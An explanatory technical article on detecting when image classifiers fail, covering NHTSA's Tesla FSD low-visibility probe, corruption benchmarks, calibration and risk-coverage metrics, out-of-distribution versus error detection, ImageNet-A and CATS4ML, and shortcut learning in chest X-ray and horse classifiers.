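On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of poor visibility because of conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The alleged fault was still defined broadly, as a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately. In November 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla how many visibility alerts each car had given during the drive, whether they included a sound, and how much time passed between the last alert and the crash.

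On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3,203,754 vehicles. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this stage as required before the agency can pursue a recall. By then, NHTSA had narrowed the alleged fault to the monitor, which it suspected of failing to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage, counts nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. (Chakraborty's figure of two injury crashes matches NHTSA's count of injury incidents, not injured people.) In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each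 of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024. The next day it began developing an update to the monitor. Tesla later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though not necessarily prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the summary that opened its engineering analysis that month, NHTSA extended its concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated" and added six recent incidents for review.

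These crashes are good evidence that the monitor can fail, but not of how often it does. When an alert is timely, the driver usually takes over and there is no crash to report, so crashes will mostly involve late or missing alerts even if the monitor works well most of the time. Estimating the miss rate would require counting every occasion when the cameras could not see properly, including those that ended safely. The crash count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

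NHTSA sought much of the missing evidence in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, the agency asked Tesla to break the delay into parts:

- from the moment an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
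- from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages.

NHTSA also asked for each version's correct alarms, false alarms and misses, the threshold that triggers it, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data. It asked about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and Tesla has to report any resulting loss of real detections. Detecting a blinded camera is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the alert. NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

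### Tesla's case for cameras

Much of Tesla's reply to the regulator is not public. The company asked for confidentiality in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested it for the whole of a later response. Readers have to piece together Tesla's case from public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk.

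Musk has argued that radar made the system worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which he wrote that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR". SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the strength of useful information relative to irrelevant variation. He added that people drive with eyes and a biological neural network, so cameras and an artificial one should be enough. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that in private messages Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made the choice. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, says such radar is now common. It also reports that Tesla engineers had warned Musk about rain or sun blinding the cameras.

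Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance when glare reaches the cameras. NHTSA has asked for a technical description of the capability, test results and a list of the cars that have it. As NHTSA reports it, the claim covers glare but not fog or dust, which can block the light from an object before it reaches the lens.

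Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, so the driver is responsible for noticing fog. But Tesla has also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA has asked the company to explain this and 14 other public statements. The agency thinks that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to step in.

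One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of driving with cameras alone. Electrek says it does not know the contents, but guesses from the title that the document shows radar detects things that cameras miss.

NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer. When it sent the July letter, the agency had neither concluded that the cars had a defect nor asked for a recall. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months. On that schedule, the case could stay open until September 2027.

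### Fog and noise in the laboratory

Researchers study the same problem in classifiers by damaging photographs on purpose. The standard collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The damage includes several types of noise and blur, weather effects such as fog, frost and snow, and digital faults such as heavy compression. The pixelated photographs in the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues come from this collection. ImageNet-C has no category for sun glare or airborne dust.

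Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet. For a network *f* and a kind of damage *c*, they add up the error rates *E* at the five severities and divide by AlexNet's total:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 kinds of damage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50 scored about 77%. But ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors even on clean photographs, about 24% compared with 43% for AlexNet. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the extra errors that the damage caused, they found that ResNet-50 did almost no better than AlexNet.

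A loss of accuracy is less dangerous when the model's confidence falls with it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested whether this happens on damaged versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. As the damage became more severe, accuracy fell and the mismatch between confidence and accuracy generally grew. Rescaling the logits to correct overconfidence on clean images helped much less on badly damaged ones. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked best overall but did not eliminate the mismatch.

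In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that confidence matched accuracy especially well in some recent networks that do not use the sliding filters of AlexNet and ResNet-50. The match still worsened on altered images, but less than in earlier generations of networks. A developer therefore has to measure a new network's overconfidence in fog rather than rely on results from older ones.

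Suppose a classifier is right 76% of the time on clear images, with an average confidence of 78%, and in thick fog its accuracy falls to 40% and its average confidence to 60%. Its confidence in fog is 20 points higher than its accuracy, but still 18 points lower than its confidence on clear images. A single foggy image may not look suspicious, because many clear images also get a confidence of 60%, but an average over many images would reveal the drop. A monitor in a car can use such an average because poor visibility affects many frames in a row, which isn't possible for a single photograph of an unlisted object.

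Detecting that the weather has changed is probably easier than deciding when the change is bad enough to matter. The simple input checks that Ferreira and colleagues describe are good at detecting the change, but an alert in every light mist would lead to alarm fatigue. ImageNet-C is of limited help in deciding when to alert, because its severity levels are settings in a program that damages still photographs and do not correspond to the distance at which a camera can still detect a car.

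### When an alarm comes too late

On the road, an alarm has a deadline. Suppose that a car is travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary vehicle, that the driver needs a time *t* to react, and that the brakes slow the car at a constant rate *a*. The distance needed to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 60 metres during a 2-second reaction time and another 64 while braking at 7 metres per second squared. To stop in time, the driver needs the alert at least 124 metres from the obstacle, or 4.1 seconds before the car would reach it at its original speed. With 3 seconds' warning, the car still hits the obstacle at about 22 metres per second, and with 1 second's warning it hits before the driver brakes. The 2-second reaction time is an assumption, and a driver who trusts the system and has looked away may need longer.

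If fog hides the stationary vehicle until it is 80 metres away, even a perfect object detector with an instant alert would warn this driver too late. The monitor has to respond to the fog before the vehicle becomes visible. For the same reason, waiting until the system loses track of the vehicle ahead is a poor way to detect a blinded camera. The car could also slow down. With these figures, the driver could stop within 80 metres at speeds up to about 22 metres per second.

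Acting early usually means accepting more false alarms. A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of one frame in 1,000 would give 108 false alarms an hour if each one reached the driver. An engineer can require the view to look bad for a full second before the alert sounds, which removes most brief flickers but uses up about a quarter of the 4.1 seconds. Fog that thickens over a kilometre leaves time for this delay, but glare that appears as the car rounds a bend may not.

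The usual scores for monitors do not account for this deadline. AUROC treats each image as a separate case, so detecting a blinded camera half a second before impact still counts as a success. If a monitor detects nine out of ten episodes of poor visibility but gives four of those alerts too late, its detection rate is 90% but its useful detection rate is 50%. Measuring the useful rate requires recordings of whole episodes, each marked with the moment the view became inadequate. NHTSA's questions about the intervals between obscured view, recognition and alert also concern whether alerts come early enough.

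How quickly a monitor must decide depends on how people use the classifier. If a clinic's software rejects a blurred photograph of a retina, a nurse can take another one while the patient is still in the chair, so a monitor that needed a full minute would be acceptable.

### What a second sensor adds

A monitor can warn the driver that the camera's view is poor, but it can't recover the missing information. Radar can supply some of it by measuring the echoes of radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and sun glare doesn't affect it. Radar and cameras therefore tend to fail for different reasons. If thick fog hid a stopped car from the camera in 40% of cases, and radar independently missed it in 10%, both would miss it in 4%.

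Musk's objection still has some force, because a second sensor adds errors of its own. Radar can return strong echoes from a bridge or a metal sign, and software that relies on them may brake needlessly. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 encounters with another vehicle happen in poor visibility. If cameras alone fail in 0.1% of the clear encounters and 10% of the others, they make about 20 errors. If cameras combined with radar fail in 0.25% and 2%, they make about 27 errors, but only 2 of those happen in poor visibility, compared with 10 for cameras alone. Both sides could be right about such a system, since Musk's claim is about overall performance and the nine crashes all happened in poor visibility. Needless braking is also usually less serious than driving into a stopped car.

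Engineers could get both advantages by using radar only when the camera images are degraded. But the system would then have to detect that degradation, which is the function NHTSA suspects of failing. Engineers could instead have the system compare the two sensors continuously and raise an alarm when radar indicates a solid object ahead that the camera system has not found. This check doesn't require the system to assess the fog, though false radar echoes would cause false alarms.

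Radar cannot replace the camera in every task. It can detect a sign beside the road as an object, but it cannot distinguish a speed limit of 50 from one of 80. When fog blocks a traffic-sign classifier's view, the car has to get the label from another source, such as a stored map, or rely on the driver.

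## Confident mistakes on ordinary photographs

An image classifier can also fail when the view is clear and the object is on its label list. ResNet-50, for example, labelled a photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. A monitor that checks for fog or unlisted objects would miss this kind of error because the picture contains neither.

Classifiers make mistakes on familiar images in every test set, but some are excusable, such as confusing two similar breeds of terrier. ImageNet-A and CATS4ML are collections of clearer mistakes, and they give some idea of why these happen.

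### Photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). It contains 7,500 unaltered photographs, which they selected in four steps:

1. They picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, leaving out ones that overlap or are easy to confuse. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is a serious error, whereas mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is not.
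2. They downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had tagged with those labels.
3. They ran ten crops of each photograph through two versions of ResNet-50. They deleted the photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence.
4. They kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, then chose clear photographs by eye.

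The selection of dragonfly images started with 81,413 photographs. Of these, the networks misclassified 8,925. Limiting repeated confusions reduced that to 1,452, from which 80 were chosen.

DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs, labelled only about 2% of them correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students who built the set get about 90% right. Since DenseNet-121 has a different design from the network used for selection, the errors must come from weaknesses that several networks of the time shared.

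After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues described some common patterns. Networks applied certain labels too broadly, labelling tricycles as bicycles and digital clocks as calculators. They relied heavily on colour and texture, and one labelled a dragonfly as a banana. They also used backgrounds as shortcuts, associating snow with shovels and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. The label for a swimming alligator changed erratically from frame to frame, with results as different as cliff, lynx and fox squirrel, so a monitor that receives video could treat such changes as a warning.

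ImageNet-A is a borderline case of in-distribution error. Hendrycks and colleagues compared it with ImageNet using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a standard network's activations differ between two collections of images. The distance between ImageNet's own validation and test sets is about 1, but ImageNet-A is about 50 from either. The distance compares whole collections, so a single photograph may still look ordinary. The selection also required low confidence in the correct label but not high confidence in a wrong one, so the classifier may have made some of the mistakes with low confidence.

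### How newer models score on ImageNet-A

The best models of 2025 score about as well on ImageNet-A as the students. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced the PE-core family of vision-language models and compared it with others, including Google's SigLIP models. All of these models matched each photograph to the names of the labels, as CLIP does, rather than using a final layer trained on ImageNet.

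| Model | Parameters in the image network | Image width in pixels | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP 2 B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.2% | 55.0% |
| PE-core B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| PE-core L | 0.3 billion | 336 | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 1.1 billion | 384 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PE-core G | 1.9 billion | 448 | 85.4% | 92.6% |

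The first and last models are 9 percentage points apart on ImageNet but 47 points apart on ImageNet-A. Developers who chose a small model because of its ImageNet score could therefore still get many of the old mistakes. The larger models also received more detailed images, so size alone may not explain the improvement. The best models score higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, probably because ImageNet-A's 200 labels are harder to confuse.

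*DINOv3* (2025) tested large models differently, leaving each network unchanged and training a new last layer on ImageNet. PE-core G scored 89.0% on ImageNet-A, DINOv3 86.9% and SigLIP 2 84.6%. Another large model, Franca, scored 84.8% on ImageNet but only 56.5% on ImageNet-A.

The new last layer raised the ImageNet accuracy of both PE-core G and SigLIP 2 by about 4 points, but their ImageNet-A scores were 4 to 6 points lower than in the first test. The layer may have learned cues that are common in ImageNet's photographs but less reliable elsewhere. The two papers may also have scored ImageNet-A differently, so the comparison is rough.

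A high score on ImageNet-A shows that a model avoids many of ResNet-50's mistakes. It is weaker evidence about the model's own mistakes, because nobody selected the photographs to fool that model. PE-core G, which scores 92.6%, still mislabels about 555 of the 7,500 photographs.

### Searching for mistakes nobody knew about

Google's CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) challenge asked people to find such mistakes. In *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) divide a model's weak spots into "known unknowns", where the model is unsure and its developers can send the image to a person, and "unknown unknowns", where the model is confident but wrong, so nobody thinks to check the image.

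Participants searched Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million photographs whose labels came mostly from software. They submitted images paired with labels, and earned points when human raters disagreed with the average score from several models. People called the ring-shaped breads in one photograph bagels, but the models called them doughnuts. That photograph could earn points twice, once for the correct label the models missed and once for the wrong label they added.

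Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, analysed the 10,668 different image-label pairs that ten participants submitted, which covered 23 labels, including "bird", "muffin", "athlete" and "funeral". The researchers tested six of Google's own models from 2015 to 2022 on these pairs and asked raters in the United States, India and Canada whether each label applied.

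For 38.5% of the pairs, no answer won two-thirds of the human votes. Of the 6,564 pairs with a clear answer, at least one model was wrong on 72.8%, and all six were wrong on 710 (10.8%). For those 710 pairs, the raters most often cited visual similarity (55%), as when something was shaped like a muffin but was not one. They also cited an unusual depiction of the object for 33% and a misleading background for 30%. An image could have more than one cause.

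These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because participants went looking for failures. The scoring rule also rewarded disagreement between people and software, which may have encouraged ambiguous submissions. When Parrish and colleagues asked raters whether the software was correct instead of whether the label applied, the group verdict changed for 35.8% of the pairs they retested. Most of these changes were to or from "ambiguous" rather than between yes and no. In one case, 92% of the American raters accepted a drawing as a bird while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure. This ambiguity matters for monitoring because engineers have to decide whose answer counts as correct before they can count the errors a monitor misses.

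### Calibration and ranking

In use, nobody has marked which answers are wrong, so a monitor has to rely on a score such as softmax confidence. That score can be useful in two different ways. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Ranking, by contrast, depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A classifier ranks its answers well if the wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than the right ones.

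Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45, and its third, eighth and tenth answers are wrong. Its average confidence is 0.824 but its accuracy is 0.7, so it is overconfident.

Engineers often measure miscalibration by sorting the images into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the group:

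$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here, $n_b$ is the number of images in group *b* and *N* is the total. If the first seven photographs form one group and the last three another, the gaps are 0.07 and 0.25, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.124.

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of them, so the AUROC, which measures ranking, is 15/21, or 0.71.

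Subtracting 0.124 from every score makes the average confidence equal to the accuracy and cuts the calibration error to about 0.076. But the order of the scores stays the same, so the confident mistake is still in third place and the AUROC is still 0.71. A classifier that gives 70% confidence to every image and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence cannot help a monitor find errors. Calibration matters when someone uses the score as a probability, for example to decide whether a further medical test is worthwhile, but a monitor that compares the score with a threshold depends on the ranking.

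### Choosing which answers to keep

A classifier doesn't have to answer every time. In selective classification, the system gives an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the image to a person or a backup. Coverage is the share of images that it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold for the ten photographs adds one answer at a time:

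| Coverage | Confidence of the newly added answer | Newly added answer | Errors so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.98 | right | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.97 | wrong | 1 | 33.3% |
| 40% | 0.95 | right | 1 | 25.0% |
| 50% | 0.92 | right | 1 | 20.0% |
| 60% | 0.88 | right | 1 | 16.7% |
| 70% | 0.80 | right | 1 | 14.3% |
| 80% | 0.70 | wrong | 2 | 25.0% |
| 90% | 0.60 | right | 2 | 22.2% |
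| 100% | 0.45 | wrong | 3 | 30.0% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. With a threshold of 0.75, the system answers for seven of the ten photographs and makes one error. To avoid that error too, it would have to reject eight, including five that it labelled correctly.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all thresholds, so lower is better. Here it is 0.187. A perfect ranking, with the three errors last, would give 0.065, and a random order would average 0.3. If the confidence of the third answer fell from 0.97 to 0.50, the AURC would drop to 0.079.

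Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend AURC because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the monitor's ranking. AUROC reflects only the ranking, so a training method that adds easily detected errors can improve it while making the whole system worse. ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate confidence, had been reported to rank predictions better than softmax confidence averaged over several runs with random units switched off. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but also found that the random switching made the classifier more accurate and gave a lower (better) AURC than ConfidNet on the ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images.

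AURC gives heavy weight to confident mistakes. In the example, the error on the third most confident prediction contributes about three-quarters of the area, because it counts at every coverage from 30% upwards. That may be too much weight for a system that will never reject more than a fifth of its images. Its developers can instead compare monitors over the range of coverage they expect to use.

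### Unfamiliar and wrong are different targets

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting OOD images is the wrong aim for a safety monitor. They define a model's scope as the set of images that it labels correctly:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for image *x* and $\Omega(x)$ is the true one. A perfect monitor would raise an alarm on every image outside this set and on no others.

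A detector of unfamiliar images, when used to catch a classifier's errors, can reject unfamiliar images that the classifier labels correctly, which makes the system less available, and accept familiar images that the classifier labels wrongly, which makes the system less safe. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is also unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs and found that a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at successive levels of brightness. An evaluator who counts the first level as unfamiliar will penalise a monitor for accepting images that the network mostly labels correctly.

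One study tested how many of a network's errors a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would catch, using the known source of each image to simulate the detector. It combined each of three familiar image sets with nine kinds of unfamiliar image: three sets of new objects, three kinds of damage and three deliberate attacks. With two networks, this made 54 scenarios. When the unfamiliar images showed new objects, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The median was lower still for damage and attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct answers.

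The 93% figure depends on the mix of images, and a realistic mix would make it much worse. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every image of a new object. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 100 out of 10,000 images show new objects, it catches 100 of the 595 errors, or 17%, because the other 495 are on familiar images.

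Guérin and colleagues also compared six monitors, including softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance. The monitors ranked differently when scored on catching the classifier's errors than when scored on detecting unfamiliar images. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which raises an alarm when activations fall outside the ranges seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. For each of the five monitors that needed a threshold, the researchers chose the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, which engineers can't do for failures they haven't yet seen.

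Another experiment left out the training images that the classifier itself had mislabelled when setting up the monitor. Engineers normally treat all training images as safe examples, but one network mislabelled 127 of its 50,000. Leaving out such images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also defines a bad case as an input that the classifier gets wrong.

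Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, objects that the usual scores for detecting unknown objects don't measure whether the classifier correctly labels the images it accepts. A system that rejected every unknown object and gave random labels to everything else would score perfectly.

Detecting unfamiliar images can still be useful. If an object is missing from the label list, the network can't label it correctly, so detecting unfamiliar images also detects errors. And if the network is right on only 38% of very bright photographs, a correct answer on one of them may owe a lot to luck. Scoring by errors would count an alarm on that answer as false, though a cautious operator might welcome it.

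An evaluator who scores a monitor by errors must also choose which images to test on, and the results will depend on how many are dark, damaged or show objects outside the classifier's categories. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images, but the right proportion depends on where the system will be used.

### Testing monitors against several kinds of failure

Jaeger and colleagues ran a broader comparison called FD-Shifts. Their six familiar image sets included tissue slides, wildlife-camera photographs and the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested confidence scores on ordinary test images, damaged images, unseen varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. They used both convolutional networks, which slide filters across an image, and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them.

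None of the published methods the study tested beat softmax confidence across the whole range. Overall, methods designed to detect unfamiliar images did best on very different new classes, but they mostly lost this advantage on similar ones and fell behind softmax confidence on damaged images. Individual datasets did not always follow this pattern. The table compares the AURC (as a percentage, lower is better) of two scores for vision transformers with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set. Mahalanobis distance was worse than softmax confidence on damaged images, as in the wider study, but it was better on the similar new classes of CIFAR-10 and worse on the very different house numbers.

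| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Damaged images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes: TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes: house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The rows with new classes leave out familiar images that the classifier mislabelled, because Jaeger and colleagues wanted those rows to measure only the response to new classes. An evaluator who looked only at the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet rows would choose Mahalanobis distance, which is worse at finding the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

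Softmax confidence was not the best score in every test. For convolutional networks on ordinary tissue slides, ConfidNet had an AURC of 0.5%, compared with 1.0% for softmax confidence (lower is better). Some of the strongest softmax results came from averaging 50 runs with random units switched off, which takes far more computation than a single run. The evidence supports using plain softmax confidence as the baseline and testing alternatives on images from the intended use.

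Rounding can make softmax confidence less useful for monitoring. With two classes, a gap of 18 between the logits gives a confidence of about 0.999999985, and a gap of 25 gives a higher one. 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1, so the monitor can't rank them. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC of a vision transformer's softmax confidence from 0.859 to 0.949. Dividing the logits by a constant before applying softmax also reduces the problem. Some earlier comparisons may have underestimated how well softmax confidence performs.

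Choosing a better classifier often reduced undetected errors more than choosing a better confidence score. On CIFAR-100, the vision transformer classified 91.6% of images correctly, compared with 73.3% for the convolutional network, and its AURC was 1.4% instead of 7.7%. The AUROC rose only from 0.873 to 0.903, so most of the gain came from making fewer mistakes. The wildlife photographs were an exception because the vision transformer was less accurate on them.

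Spratling's later benchmark uses a single measure to test classifiers on clean, damaged and deliberately altered images, as well as on unknown objects. Even networks trained with leading methods for robustness had weaknesses on some types of image. Good results on one kind of failure therefore don't reliably predict results on the others, for either classifiers or monitors.

### Why checking the image is not enough

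Whether a photograph causes an error depends on the classifier as well as the photograph. PE-core G correctly labels most of the ImageNet-A pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. A monitor that examines only the image would give the same result for both networks, so it cannot distinguish the one that is wrong from the one that is right. Checks for blur, bad light or unfamiliar content would not flag a clear picture of a squirrel, even when the classifier mislabels it.

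Comparing several classifiers can help only if they make different mistakes. DenseNet-121 failed on almost all the photographs chosen to fool ResNet-50, and 710 of the CATS4ML pairs fooled six models at once. Agreement between similar networks is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. A larger, more recent model may be a better check, but a device that can run it could perhaps use it as the main classifier instead.

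A monitor for these failures should be judged by how many errors it catches and how many correct answers it rejects. Suppose a classifier makes 800 errors on 10,000 familiar images, and each of two monitors rejects 1,000 images. If the first catches 300 errors and the second catches 500, the error rate among the remaining answers is 5.6% with the first and 3.3% with the second. The second monitor is safer and rejects fewer correct answers, even if the first is better at detecting unfamiliar objects.

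Some confident mistakes will pass any threshold that leaves the system useful. To estimate how many, people have to check a random sample of the answers that the monitor accepted. If they check 300 and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate among accepted answers is below 1%, provided the images stay similar. For a classifier that processes a million images a year, that could still mean almost 10,000 undetected mistakes.

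## Right answers for the wrong reasons: chest X-rays and copyright tags

Checking a sample of a classifier's answers shows how often they are right, but not how the network reached them. The network may have learned a shortcut, such as recognising an object by a logo in the corner of the photograph. It will then keep giving right answers as long as the logo appears with the object.

### A pneumonia detector and the hospitals it learned from

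In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from some hospitals and tested them on X-rays from others. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The table gives each network's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked X-rays with pneumonia above those without it, on images not used in training.

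| Training hospitals | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the hospitals separately. The difference comes from the pairs of X-rays that the AUROC compares. At the hospitals' overall pneumonia rates, about 73% of the pairs in the combined test set consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would get all of those pairs right, and Zech and colleagues calculated that it would score 0.861.

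The X-rays contain plenty of information about where they were taken. Networks trained to identify the hospital were right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side were especially helpful, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

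A network could tell whether a chest X-ray came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 images. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored one department's images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a detector trained at a single hospital could learn to predict it from where the X-ray was taken instead of from signs of disease.

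These results show that a pneumonia detector could have used the hospital as a clue, but not that it did. A further experiment gives better evidence. Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but the researchers varied how the cases were split between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on both together | AUROC in Indiana |
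|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the network scored on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the lower it scored on X-rays from Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

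The original detector, which learned from both hospitals, still had the highest score of the three networks in Indiana, so the main harm was a test result that made it look much better than it was. Performance was worse at a new hospital by a statistically significant margin in only three of five comparisons. Differences in labelling may explain part of the drop, since the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

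### Horses with a copyright tag

In the X-ray study, clues to the hospital were spread across the image. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a shortcut that is easier to see. They compared a deep network with an older design, a Fisher-vector classifier, which summarises patterns in small image patches and computes a weighted sum. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, the two were almost equally good at picking out horses, with average precision (a measure of ranking) of 81.6% and 80.5%.

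The older classifier recognised horses mainly by a copyright tag, which appears near the bottom left of about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The deep network's response to the horse photograph was almost the same with and without the tag.

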